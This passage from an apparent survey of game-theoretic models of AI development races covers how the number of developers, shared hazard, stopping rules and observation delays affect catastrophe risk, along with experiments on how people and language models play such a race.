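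Two is the worst number of developers when the prize is worth no more than the harm from a catastrophe. When the prize is worth four times that harm, three developers are worse than two, because each developer's share of the prize is then a large part of what it would lose in a catastrophe, and that share shrinks as the number of developers grows.

These percentages describe the best case. Everyone being as reckless as possible is also an equilibrium, since no developer can then lower the danger by being stricter alone. Polborn cites the economist Jack Hirshleifer's argument that players in games of this kind would naturally coordinate on the best equilibrium, and adds that the best one is the only equilibrium if they choose one after another. But if the race is decisive enough, maximum recklessness is the only equilibrium, no matter how small the prize.

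Complete safety is possible if everyone knows a limit below which there is no risk and the danger starts abruptly above it. In the two-developer race with low decisiveness, neither developer would exceed that limit if going 10 per cent further added more than about 0.7 percentage points of catastrophe risk.

### Market structure

Whether a new competitor adds danger also depends on the resources it brings. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts more of it from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. This conflicts with an earlier result by Polborn, one of the three authors. In this model, a firm that spends more on safety is less likely to reach AGI first, and a rival that has spent less may reach it instead.

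Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on danger reverses once there are so many firms that reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, more resources can improve safety when there are few firms. This is probably because a firm that expects to gain from AGI also wants to survive its arrival, so it spends some of the resources on safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, instead of always taxing or restricting resources.

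The authors also expect rivals to slow down when a firm credibly commits to more safety, and they see a similar benefit in a cautious public project. Gan finds that, near the equilibrium, rivals slow down only if the prize for winning is more than N(N − 2) times what each laboratory keeps without winning, where N is the number of laboratories. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With two laboratories, any prize is enough to slow rivals down. With three, it must be more than 3 times what each keeps without winning, and with five, more than 15 times.

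In Gan's model, each laboratory has its own computing power, so a new laboratory adds to the total instead of dividing it. Each uses 5 per cent of its computing power for safety and chooses how much to use for capability research.

| | Computing power for research | Length of the race | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
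| Four or five laboratories | 95%, the maximum | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, contest half as decisive | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Three, speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |

Halving the decisiveness of the contest reduces the risk slightly more than removing one of the three laboratories, because the contest is the main reason a laboratory is unwilling to delay. Three laboratories acting together would accept a month's delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard by 0.25 per cent, enough to make up for getting their profits later. A laboratory acting alone would require a reduction of 8.3 per cent. Of this, 7.5 percentage points come from the contest and 0.5 from ignoring the danger to the other two.

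These values depend on Gan's assumption that three racing laboratories have a research share of 50 per cent. Gan chooses the decisiveness that produces this share. They also depend on the assumption that the total danger at a given research share is the same for any number of laboratories. If each laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger, research shares can fall as more join, but the total risk still rises as the number of laboratories increases from one to five.

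In this model, requiring more safety work lowers the risk less than expected. If every laboratory has to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, all three raise their research share to 75 per cent, the maximum left to them, and the risk falls only from 75 to 54 per cent. Publishing all capability findings immediately would work much better, because no laboratory could get ahead and all would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. In practice, however, publication is late and incomplete, and it would also help foreign rivals.

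### When developers buy both safety and speed

In *Safety and performance with competing managers*, part of a web series on modelling AI governance, each developer buys as much safety and as much performance as it likes, rather than splitting a single budget between them. A developer that buys s units of safety avoids causing a disaster with probability s/(1 + s). If every developer avoids causing one, they share a prize of 1 in proportion to their performance. Otherwise, none of them profits.

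Suppose there are two developers, each unit of safety costs 0.05, and a disaster costs only the prize. In equilibrium, each developer avoids causing a disaster 59 per cent of the time, so both avoid it only 35 per cent of the time. If they chose their safety jointly, each would avoid it 74 per cent of the time and both would 55 per cent of the time. Each developer buys too little safety because it pays for all of its own safety but gets only half of the prize that this safety protects.

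When safety gets cheaper, developers buy more of it, though they also spend some of the savings on performance. If performance gets cheaper instead, they only buy more performance, because a developer that put the savings into safety would protect its rival as much as itself and fall behind.

A higher price for computing power can increase or reduce safety. If stronger systems are harder to make safe, developers may cut performance enough to end up safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that among equal developers, this happens if and only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. It also finds that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make disaster as unlikely as one wishes. But subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often reduces safety.

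### What produces zero, partial or full safety

| Type of race | No safety | Partial safety | Full safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known capabilities, highest score wins | No lead | Lead smaller than enmity | Lead at least equal to enmity |
| Unknown capabilities, n developers | Only as µ approaches 0 | µ below en | µ at least en |
| Two equal developers, luck plays a part | Only as m grows without limit | m above 2/e | m at most 2/e |
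| Most reckless developer sets the danger | Very decisive race, or all expect recklessness | Less decisive race, risk rises gradually | Risk rises sharply above a known limit, and all expect restraint |

In the first three races, a small lead or a little luck is enough to prevent zero safety. Zero safety is more robust when the most reckless developer determines the danger, because each developer then has reason to skip safety if it merely expects another to be reckless.

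A developer will choose full safety only if giving up a little safety gains it little, either because doing so hardly improves its chance of winning or because losing to a safe rival is acceptable. Models that offer only a choice between safe and unsafe development leave out partial safety, which is where most of these races end up. Partial safety can still mean a high risk. Suppose two developers are equally matched and enmity is 1. If accepting ten percentage points more risk than its rival raises a developer's chance of winning only from 50 to 60 per cent, both still accept about a 51 per cent risk of disaster.

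## Races in which developers can stop and respond

A developer that chooses its level of safety only once cannot react when a rival slows down. If developers can watch each other and choose again, the outcome can change even when every payoff stays the same.

In the earlier stag hunt, where the probability of disaster was 50 per cent, two developers that chose at the same time could end up both safe or both unsafe. Suppose instead that one chooses first and the other sees that choice before making its own. The second does best to copy the first, so the first chooses safety, because a safe race is worth 60 to each developer and an unsafe one is worth 30.

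An unsafe race is still a Nash equilibrium. If the second developer plans to be unsafe whatever happens, the first does best to be unsafe too, and neither gains by changing its plan. But the second developer would not carry out this plan against a safe rival, because it would get 50 by being unsafe and 60 by being safe. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* rules out such plans. It requires each developer's plan to be the best from every situation that could arise, including those nobody expects to reach. In this game, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium leads to a safe race.

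Observation doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because the second developer cuts safety whatever the first has done.

### How far the race goes

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two developers that advance their technology at the same speed until they decide to stop. They assume that stopping is permanent, because a developer might find it too costly to rebuild its teams and infrastructure. A developer that has stopped still earns income from the technology it has, but this income shrinks if its rival continues. A disaster can permanently end both developers' income, but only while at least one of them is still developing. The *hazard*, meaning the rate at which disaster strikes per unit of time, depends on the leader's technology.

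If a developer's rival has stopped, going on a little longer raises all the developer's future income by some proportion but brings a small chance of losing all of it. The developer therefore continues as long as the proportional gain exceeds this risk. For example, if another month would add 5 per cent to future income, the developer should go on at a 3 per cent risk but stop at a 6 per cent risk.

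This comparison gives an upper limit to the race, or *ceiling*. It is the first level of technology at which two tied developers would each face a hazard at least as large as the gain from advancing alone. Suppose both have reached it. If one stops, the other stops too, because the gain from going on no longer exceeds the risk, even against a rival that will never advance again. Each developer therefore knows that it can end the race by stopping. Going on while the rival also advances would be worse than going on alone, which is already no better than stopping, so neither goes past the ceiling. The argument extends to more than two developers, because the last one still advancing would stop, the last two know this, and so on.

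The lower limit, or *floor*, is the point where a developer would stop if its rival had never left the start. Fudenberg and Koh call this the monopolist's choice. They assume that a more advanced rival never reduces a developer's proportional gain from advancing, so the last developer to stop gets at least as far as the floor. The two never stop together below the ceiling, because either would do better to wait a moment, see the other stop and continue alone. They either stop together at the ceiling or stop at different levels below it.

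The limits can still allow a very dangerous race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, advancing enlarges a developer's market at a rate of 0.3. When the two developers are level, advancing also takes customers from the rival, which adds another 0.5. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4 as the technology advances. Their formulas give the following results.

| Where development ends | Level of technology | Probability of disaster by then |
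|---|---|---|
| Best joint stopping point | 1.0 | 22% |
| Floor | 1.9 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.5 | 78% |

The stopping point that is best for the developers jointly comes much earlier, because customers taken from a rival add nothing to their combined income. Fudenberg and Koh also calculate what happens when one developer stops first and the other responds. With these values, the first developer stops only at the ceiling, so both developers reach it.

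The ceiling also depends on the danger ending when development ends. If systems already built remain dangerous, stopping avoids only the further increase in hazard, so a severe but constant hazard deters nobody. Raising the hazard at every level then prolongs the race, because developers have less future income to protect. In the example above, there would be no ceiling if existing systems remained dangerous.

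### When news of a stop travels slowly

A developer that stops first hopes that its rival will follow. Until the rival learns of the stop, the developer loses income to the rival and remains exposed to the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival learns of the stop after a random delay.

In their example, a developer's own progress raises its income at a rate of 0.5 and its rival's progress lowers it at 0.25. The discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard is constant at 1. If the unit of time is a year, the chance of disaster in each year of racing is 63 per cent. For a developer that now earns 1 a year, the expected values are

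both stop: 1/0.1 = 10

both race forever: 1/(0.1 + 1 − 0.5 + 0.25) = 1.18

stops, but the rival never learns of it: 1/(0.1 + 1 + 0.25) = 0.74

In each case the developer divides its current income by the discount rate plus the hazard, minus the rate at which its income grows. If news arrives at an average rate of ω per year, stopping first is worth

0.74 + (10 − 0.74) × ω/(ω + 1.35)

This equals 1.18, the value of racing forever, when ω is 1/15, which means an average delay of 15 years. With longer delays, racing forever is an equilibrium and makes disaster certain, although both developers would much prefer to stop together. There may also be equilibria in which both stop.

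An average delay of 15 years is implausibly long. With that delay, the news has only a one in 16 chance of arriving before the disaster, but stopping first is still worthwhile because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing. When the hazard is lower, the news must arrive sooner to make stopping first worthwhile. At a hazard of 0.6, endless racing is an equilibrium once the average delay exceeds seven years.

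With faster news, both developers eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would like the other to stop first. If the average delay is one month, stopping first is worth 9.1 and stopping second is worth 9.6. This is a *war of attrition*, in which each side holds out hoping the other will give way. It tends to be short, because each month that both keep racing lowers each developer's payoff by about 0.6, more than the advantage of stopping second. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if news is fast enough, the race goes past the ceiling on average by an amount of the same order as the delay.

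### Trust in a rival's rationality

These results assume that each developer knows its rival is rational. In the last part of the paper, each developer thinks its rival may be one that never stops, whatever the danger. A rival that didn't believe in the danger would behave the same way. Fudenberg and Koh first used "trust" to mean the belief that a rival is rational, then renamed it "perceived rationality" in the August version of the paper.

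The outcome falls into one of three zones. With the values above and an average delay of two years, they are as follows.

| Trust in the rival | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Both race until disaster |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Rational developers stop at once, or both race until disaster |
| Above 17.4% | Rational developers can stop at once, and two of them seldom race forever |

In the middle zone, a developer will stop if it expects a rational rival to stop at the same time, but it won't stop first. In the top zone, it would rather stop first than race forever. At 50 per cent trust, the chance that two rational developers never stop is at most 4.4 per cent in any equilibrium.

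These thresholds are low because a joint stop is so valuable in this example. High trust also doesn't prevent disaster if the rival in fact never stops. If each developer has a 50 per cent chance of being rational, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one of the two will race on, in which case disaster is certain.

Faster detection can make outcomes worse before it makes them better. The next table shows the expected value of four plans when trust is about 8 per cent. A rational rival stops today under the first two plans, but under the third it races until it learns that the developer has stopped.

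| Average delay | Stop today with the rival | Wait for proof that the rival has stopped | Stop first | Both race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 months | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 12 months | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 5 months | 1.51 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 1.18 |

If proof that the other developer has stopped takes 40 months to arrive, waiting for it means racing for a long time in great danger, so rational developers can stop together. If it takes 12 months, that is soon enough that each developer prefers to wait. But when both wait, neither stops, so the proof never comes. Stopping first isn't worthwhile either, so the only equilibrium is to race until disaster. The same holds for all delays between about 7 and 28 months.

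With a five-month delay, the rival would respond soon enough to make stopping first better than racing forever. The improvement is small at first, since the probability that two rational developers race forever could still be as high as 75 per cent. Even if news were instant, that probability could be as high as 30 per cent at this level of trust.

### Holding research to a safe pace

A developer that pauses can often start again. If it can, the argument for the ceiling fails, because its rival can't be sure that it will stay stopped. The threat to resume can support either longer races or earlier restraint.

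Fudenberg and Koh study this case in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Dario Amodei had called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking developers would do this without a government forcing them to.

Each developer can change its speed at any time, from zero up to a maximum. The safe level of capability rises at a fixed fraction g of the maximum speed. There is no danger while the leader's capability is at or below the safe level. If the leader exceeds it, a disaster can strike both developers, even during a pause, until the safe level catches up.

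Suppose the developers are level at the safe limit and the hazard above it is constant. At full speed, a developer's own progress raises its profit at a rate u, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate v. If both race instead of keeping to the safe pace, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(u − v), but both take on the hazard. They do at least as well at the safe pace if

hazard ≥ (1 − g)(u − v)

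Below this threshold, lasting restraint is impossible, because either developer can guarantee itself at least the payoff of a joint race by racing, whatever its rival does. A developer that races from a tie never falls behind, so it faces the same danger as in a joint race, and the worst its rival can do is race too.

Whether racing is an equilibrium depends on a second comparison. A developer whose rival is bound to race suffers from the rival's progress whatever it does. If it holds a lead and slows to the safe pace, it avoids the danger until the rival catches up, but its profit grows more slowly by (1 − g)u. Racing at every point is therefore an equilibrium only if

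hazard ≤ (1 − g)u

Between the two thresholds, both a safe pace and a race are equilibria. The next table uses u = 2 and v = 1, as in Fudenberg and Koh's examples, and gives the hazard as the chance of disaster in a year spent above the safe limit.

| Speed of safety progress | Lasting restraint is impossible below | Constant racing is not an equilibrium above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of maximum speed | 59% | 83% |
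| 50% | 39% | 63% |
| 90% | 10% | 18% |

The thresholds are high partly because these developers care only about their own profits, and a year at full speed multiplies a developer's profit by about seven if the rival stands still. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if developers also counted the harm to society.

In one example between the thresholds, a developer expects a payoff of 0.40 per unit of current profit if both developers keep a safe pace and 0.345 if both race. If it has a small lead and slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival races throughout, it expects 0.340. It will therefore slow down only if it expects the rival to do the same.

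In this middle range, developers can sustain the safe pace through a threat that if either departs from it, both will race forever. The threat is credible, as subgame perfection requires, because racing is the best response to a rival that races. It is harsher than conditional safety in the earlier repeated race, where a developer returned to safety as soon as its rival did. At hazards above the second threshold, developers can sustain the safe pace without this threat.

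When the hazard is below the first threshold, developers might still slow down for a while. Fudenberg and Koh prove that two developers starting level at the safe limit race forever in every subgame-perfect equilibrium if, in addition,

discount rate + hazard > (u² + v²)/(u − v)

With u = 2 and v = 1, the right side is 5. If safety progresses at half the maximum speed, the hazard is below 0.5, so the discount rate must be above 4.5. Income a year away is then worth about 1 per cent of income today. The theorem therefore covers only very impatient developers and doesn't rule out temporary restraint by more patient ones.

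A patient developer also has more reason to show restraint when the hazard grows during the race, because it gives more weight to the dangerous later years. If the hazard above the limit is constant, the discount rate doesn't affect the two thresholds. Faster safety progress helps because developers give up less growth by staying at the safe limit, but it may not rule out a race. If the hazard starts at zero and rises with the distance above the limit, a race only slightly faster than safety progress stays fairly safe for a long time, so racing can remain an equilibrium however close safety progress comes to the maximum speed.

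Developers that would keep to the safe limit may not return to it once they are well above it, because they would have to pause while the danger continues and their profits do not grow. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 (a 59 per cent chance of disaster in a year), safety progresses at half the maximum speed and the discount rate is 3. Two equally advanced developers then pause if the limit will catch up within about six weeks, and otherwise race on. At a discount rate of 1.5, they are willing to wait a little over three months.

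Developers have even less reason to hold back when they can make progress in secret. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a new system becomes visible only when its developer deploys it, after a fixed delay. A developer can then race without being seen during the delay and keep the lead it gains. Their formula gives the longest delay at which a safe pace is still an equilibrium. Here, the discount rate is 3 and safety progress is at half the maximum speed.

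| Chance of disaster in a year above the safe limit | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 45% | 1 month |
| 50% | 2.4 months |
| 55% | 4.2 months |
| 59% | 7.3 months |
| 63% or more | Any |

In this calculation, a system becomes dangerous only when its developer deploys it. If internal use is also dangerous, a developer that cheats by racing in secret is at risk sooner.

The best agreement for the developers may not be the safest. If the discount rate and the hazard add up to less than u, there can be an equilibrium in which the two developers take turns racing past the limit and each earns more than it would at the safe pace.

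### How the prize and the shared danger set the speed

Developers race partly to win customers from each other and partly because each bears only some of the danger it creates. Gan separates these two causes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In this model, each developer chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research and keeps that share throughout the race, so developers can't respond to each other during it.

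The earlier figure of 8.3 per cent, the cut in cumulative hazard that a developer acting alone requires before it accepts a month's delay, comes from the formula

N × d + k × (N − 1) × w

Here N is the number of developers, d is the monthly discount rate, k is the proportional improvement in a developer's odds against a rival from a month's head start, and w is the prize's share of everything at stake. A developer that arrives a month earlier gains d by getting its payoff sooner and k(N − 1)w/N through better odds of winning. It weighs these gains only against the danger to its own payoff, which survives or fails with the whole industry. Its own systems contribute 1/N of the industry's hazard, so multiplying both gains by N gives the formula. With N = 3, d = 0.25 per cent, k = 7.5 per cent and w = 0.5, the result is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent.

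Gan removes each force in turn.

| | Computing power for research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both forces present | 50% | 75% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 12% |
| Each developer counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Joint decision | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first eliminates 91 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and a joint decision. If developers first count all the danger they add, removing the contest eliminates only the remaining 39 per cent. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A developer that counts a third of the danger it adds behaves as if every gain from speed, including the gain from better odds of winning, were three times as large.

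The contest accounts for 65 per cent of the difference, averaged over the two orders. When Gan lowers the model's risk from racing from 75 per cent to 25 per cent, the contest's average share falls to 44 per cent, and the neglected danger to others becomes the larger cause. The effect of a policy against either cause therefore depends on how dangerous the race is.

A single developer slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three developers commits to the joint research share of 0.06 per cent, the others reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls to 57 per cent, and this reduction is about a quarter of what it would be if all three slowed down.

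### Where the models disagree

The table compares the assumptions of Fudenberg and Koh's model with permanent stops, their model with changing speeds, and Gan's model with fixed research shares.

| | Permanent stops | Changing speeds | Fixed research shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Two | Two | Usually three |
| Can they respond to each other? | Yes, by stopping | Yes, at any moment | No |
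| Source of danger | The leader's technology | The leader's distance above the safe limit | Every developer's systems |
| When does the danger end? | When both have stopped | When safety has caught up | When AI surpasses human experts in every field |

The models differ most on whether voluntary restraint can last. In Gan's model, a pledge to keep to the joint pace fails even though racing carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is an equilibrium when the danger is great enough. Much of the difference comes from whether developers can respond to a breach. In Gan's model the others never react, so a developer that breaks the pledge keeps its advantage for the whole race. Gan accepts that strategies which change over time could alter the result. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan lets two countries detect and respond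 to a breach, and restraint can hold for a time.

One developer's decision to stop also affects its rivals differently across the models. With permanent stops and perfect observation, a rival at the ceiling stops too. In Gan's race with fixed shares, rivals slow down only partly. In the model of two countries, the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader halts, this source runs out as the follower catches up, so the follower slows down even if it would rather race.

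The models also differ on the effect of safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress favours restraint because it raises the speed at which developers can work without danger. In Gan's race with fixed shares, it makes developers speed up. If safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive, the risk at the old speed falls from 75 to 63 per cent. But the developers raise their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, and the risk ends up at 66 per cent. Gan's developers always face some danger, and better safety research reduces how much of it a month's delay would remove. The effect of safety research on a race's speed may therefore depend on whether it creates a safe pace or only makes every pace less dangerous.

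## What people and language models do in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han ran the race as an experiment with real money to find out what people choose when they face the payoffs, which may differ from what a calculating developer would choose. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 completed the experiment. The software paired participants at random, and each played a company competing for technological supremacy.

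In every round, both participants chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. They then saw each other's choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. Under the rules, a race lasts nine rounds on average, and whoever is ahead at the end wins 100. The instructions mistakenly gave the average as ten, and the 173 races averaged 9.6.

A participant's risk of disaster was proportional to the share of rounds in which they were unsafe, as in Han and colleagues' race. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, and the other rules were the same for everyone. Only participants who won or tied could suffer a disaster.

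### What the payoffs recommend

The benchmark is the total payoffs worked out earlier for participants who make the same choice in every round. A safe race gives each participant 59 and an unsafe race gives each 68p, where p is the chance of avoiding disaster, so both do better in a safe race once the maximum risk exceeds 13 per cent. A safe race is an equilibrium when the maximum risk is above 51.5 per cent, because a participant who cuts safety while the other stays safe then expects 121.6p, which is less than 59. An unsafe race is an equilibrium up to about 92 per cent, beyond which 68p is less than the 5.4 a participant would get by staying safe while the other does not.

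| Maximum risk | Unsafe, rival safe | Unsafe, rival unsafe | Equilibria | How likely the rival must be to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 61.2 | Both unsafe | Safety never pays |
| 60% | 48.6 | 27.2 | Both safe, both unsafe | 68% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 6.8 | Both safe, both unsafe | 3% |

By this benchmark, everyone should choose unsafe development at 10 per cent, and almost everyone should choose safety at 90 per cent. At 60 per cent, the right choice depends on what a participant expects the rival to do.

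Participants could also mix safe and unsafe choices, and a little unsafe development can raise the expected payoff even at the highest risk. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90 per cent and the rival is always safe. A participant who is unsafe once finishes half a step ahead and has a 10 per cent risk of disaster. The expected payoff is 0.9 × 110.4, or about 99, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout.

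Finishing slightly behind can also raise a participant's expected payoff, because the loser never suffers a disaster. A participant who starts safe and then copies an always unsafe rival loses by half a step but keeps 0.6 + 8 × 2 = 16.6. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that is more than twice the 6.8 a participant can expect from being unsafe throughout and tying.

### Four strategies

To allow for such responses, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, conditionally safe, and one that starts unsafe and then copies the rival. The strategies spread by imitation in a population of 100.

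With strong imitation, always being unsafe is the most common strategy when the maximum risk is below about 20 per cent. Between 20 and 60 per cent, the most common strategy is to start unsafe and then copy the other player. This hardly makes the race safer, because two players who do this keep copying each other's unsafe first move. Above 60 per cent, conditional safety is the most common strategy, and two players who use it stay safe throughout.

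The payoffs explain the order. At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, a player who starts unsafe and then copies a conditionally safe rival expects about 61.6, slightly more than the 59 from a safe race. This advantage disappears at about 65 per cent, where conditional safety becomes an equilibrium. An unsafe race stops being an equilibrium at about 76 per cent, where the 16.6 from following half a step behind exceeds the 68p from a tie. If players couldn't copy a rival, an unsafe race would remain an equilibrium up to 92 per cent.

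### What people did

People responded to risk much less than the model predicts. The next table shows the share of unsafe choices in the model with strong imitation, as Pham and colleagues reconstructed it, and the share among participants' choices from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 56.4% |

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered predictions that people would be safer at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and that their general attitude to risk would affect how safely they played. Neither prediction held. Before the race, participants chose among six gambles, ranging from a certain payment to a coin flip between 2 and 70, and their choice did not predict how often they were unsafe in the race.

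The evidence that the lowest risk made people act less safely is also weak. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and about two thirds of its members were South African, compared with fewer than a quarter in the 60 per cent group. The difference of about eight percentage points between these groups is no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

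The evolutionary model can come close to the observed rates, but only with very weak imitation and a 5 per cent chance of switching strategy at random. Both settings pull the population towards an even mix of strategies, which would produce a middling rate of unsafe choices at any level of risk. The fit is therefore weak evidence that people reason in the way the four strategies describe.

### The rival's last move and falling behind

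The best predictor of a participant's choice was the rival's previous move. If a participant had a 50 per cent chance of choosing unsafe after the rival played safe, that chance would rise to about 70 per cent after the rival played unsafe. An unsafe first move also predicted more unsafe choices later, but this effect was much smaller, raising a 50 per cent chance to about 55 per cent. It was only marginally significant once the analysis included the rival's previous move.

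Part of the apparent effect of the rival's last move may reflect lasting differences between pairs. In the preregistered analysis, which gives each pair its own overall tendency to be unsafe, the effect is less than half as large and falls just short of significance. That analysis may understate the effect, because two people who keep responding to each other's unsafe moves also look like a pair with an unsafe tendency.

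The paper's estimates support the claim in its title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, only in some situations. The next table shows the estimated chance that a participant will be unsafe when one step behind, if the same participant would be 50 per cent likely to be unsafe when level.

| Choices in the last round | Chance of an unsafe choice one step behind |
|---|---|
| Both safe | 57% |
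| Participant safe, rival unsafe | 52% |
| Participant unsafe, rival safe | 46% |
| Both unsafe | 45% |

After making an unsafe choice, participants who were behind were less likely to make another than those who were ahead. The effect after two safe choices is only just significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the first move. It may still be real, and even larger than it looks, because people who are often unsafe tend to get ahead, so comparing leaders with followers partly compares reckless people with cautious ones.

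All these patterns come from analyses that the researchers chose after their predictions had failed. Together, the measured factors explain little of the variation in individual choices. The response to a rival's move is still credible, because people also commonly copy each other's last move in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the race in August 2026. Each model played against a copy of itself, with 60 players per model. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. People were unsafe 56 per cent of the time.

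Most of these models are small, cheap versions, although the study's title calls them frontier models. For five of the models, the study reports the share of unsafe choices at each level of maximum risk, based on ten races per level.

| Maximum risk | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
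| 60% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

The two GPT models hardly responded to the risk, while the Gemini models became safer as it rose. Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, choosing unsafe development in almost every round at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. Its overall unsafe rate of 33 per cent suggests that it was also nearly always safe at the middle risk level of 60 per cent. A player who expects the rival to make the same choice would maximise its expected payoff this way, since two unsafe players expect 61.2, 27.2 and 6.8 as the risk rises, while two safe players always expect 59. The model played against a copy of itself, so that expectation was correct, but the results don't show whether it reasoned this way.

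People differed from one another much more than copies of the same model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the human players into four rough types. About 39 per cent were cautious starters, and half started aggressively or matched the rival's moves. The rest either took risks to catch up or stuck with their earlier choices. Among GPT-5-nano's players, 99 per cent were cautious starters, compared with almost none of the Gemini models' players.

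Players can also be unsafe about equally often for different reasons. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but the rival's last move contributed only 7 per cent of the information that helped predict the model's choices, compared with 48 per cent for people. The best predictor of GPT-5-nano's choices was how far ahead or behind it was. Of the seven models, only Claude Sonnet 5, at 51 per cent, resembled people in how much the rival's last move contributed.

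Instructions affected the models far more than the stated risk did. When the prompt described the company's executive as risk-seeking instead of very cautious, the share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that uses a language model to simulate its rivals could therefore get very different answers by changing the description of the executive.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. The researchers tested this thoroughly only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not in the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the new state of the race after a round correctly only 22 per cent of the time. When the researchers told it the immediate consequences of each choice, its share of unsafe choices rose from 52 to 61 per cent. That share also varied with the story used to present the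 same game, from zero in a story about technology to about a third in some others.

### Three to five players

The study also includes 180 races with three to five players. In each race, all the players are copies of the same GPT model, one of the two tested. In theory, larger races should be less safe, as in the earlier race models. If each player makes the same choice throughout, a safe race in this game is an equilibrium when the maximum risk is above about 69 per cent with three players, 78 per cent with four and 83 per cent with five. At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, it is an equilibrium only with two players.

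| Players | Unsafe choices, GPT-5.4-nano | Unsafe choices, GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 83.7% | 16.2% |
| Four | 87.0% | 26.8% |
| Five | 84.0% | 21.9% |

Neither rate rises steadily as races get larger, but these races don't isolate the effect of size, because the larger ones also had different round payoffs and a longer prompt.

Again, falling behind had no uniform effect. When given no description of its executive, GPT-5-nano acted unsafely 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. When the executive was described as risk-seeking, it acted unsafely 63 per cent of the time when leading and 50 per cent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal occurs because reckless players take the lead, which also complicates the human results.

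### From the laboratory to real developers

The rates of unsafe choices are weak evidence of how often real developers will cut safety, because the stakes were tiny. 100 units were worth £2. At the highest risk, someone facing an always safe rival could expect 24 pence from always being unsafe and £1.18 from staying safe. Many people might accept that loss for the excitement of winning, or not notice it. A company that could lose its business has more reason to calculate its expected payoffs, which would probably make it safer than the participants at a risk of 90 per cent and less safe at 10 per cent.

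The experiments also cover only private risk, where a disaster ruins the winner but not the loser. A participant who stayed half a step behind an unsafe rival was therefore protected from disaster. If the winner's disaster also ruined the loser, that participant's expected payoff at the highest risk would fall from 16.6 to about 1.7. Neither experiment shows whether people become more careful when they endanger others, or less careful when others endanger them.

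Real developers are organisations whose managers, investors and safety staff may disagree. They don't know the probability of disaster and can't see exactly what their rivals did last month, whereas participants saw every unsafe choice immediately. The finding most likely to apply to real developers is that participants tended to respond to a rival's unsafe choice with one of their own. If people act more safely after a rival's safe move, a developer that only appears safe could get the same response, but neither experiment let anyone pledge safety and secretly break the pledge.

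### When players can break a promise

The closest human evidence on hidden cheating comes from a trust game in *Teams Promise But Do Not Deliver* (Nielsen, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2017). The second player could send a message to the first, who then decided whether to rely on the second player. If the first player did so, the second could cooperate or keep more money by not cooperating. Cooperation sometimes failed by chance, so a first player who ended up with nothing could not tell bad luck from a broken promise. Some players were individual students, and others were teams of two who had to agree through a private chat.

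| | Individuals | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to cooperate | 73% | 78% |
| First player relied on them | 64% | 53% |
| Cooperated | 45% | 26% |
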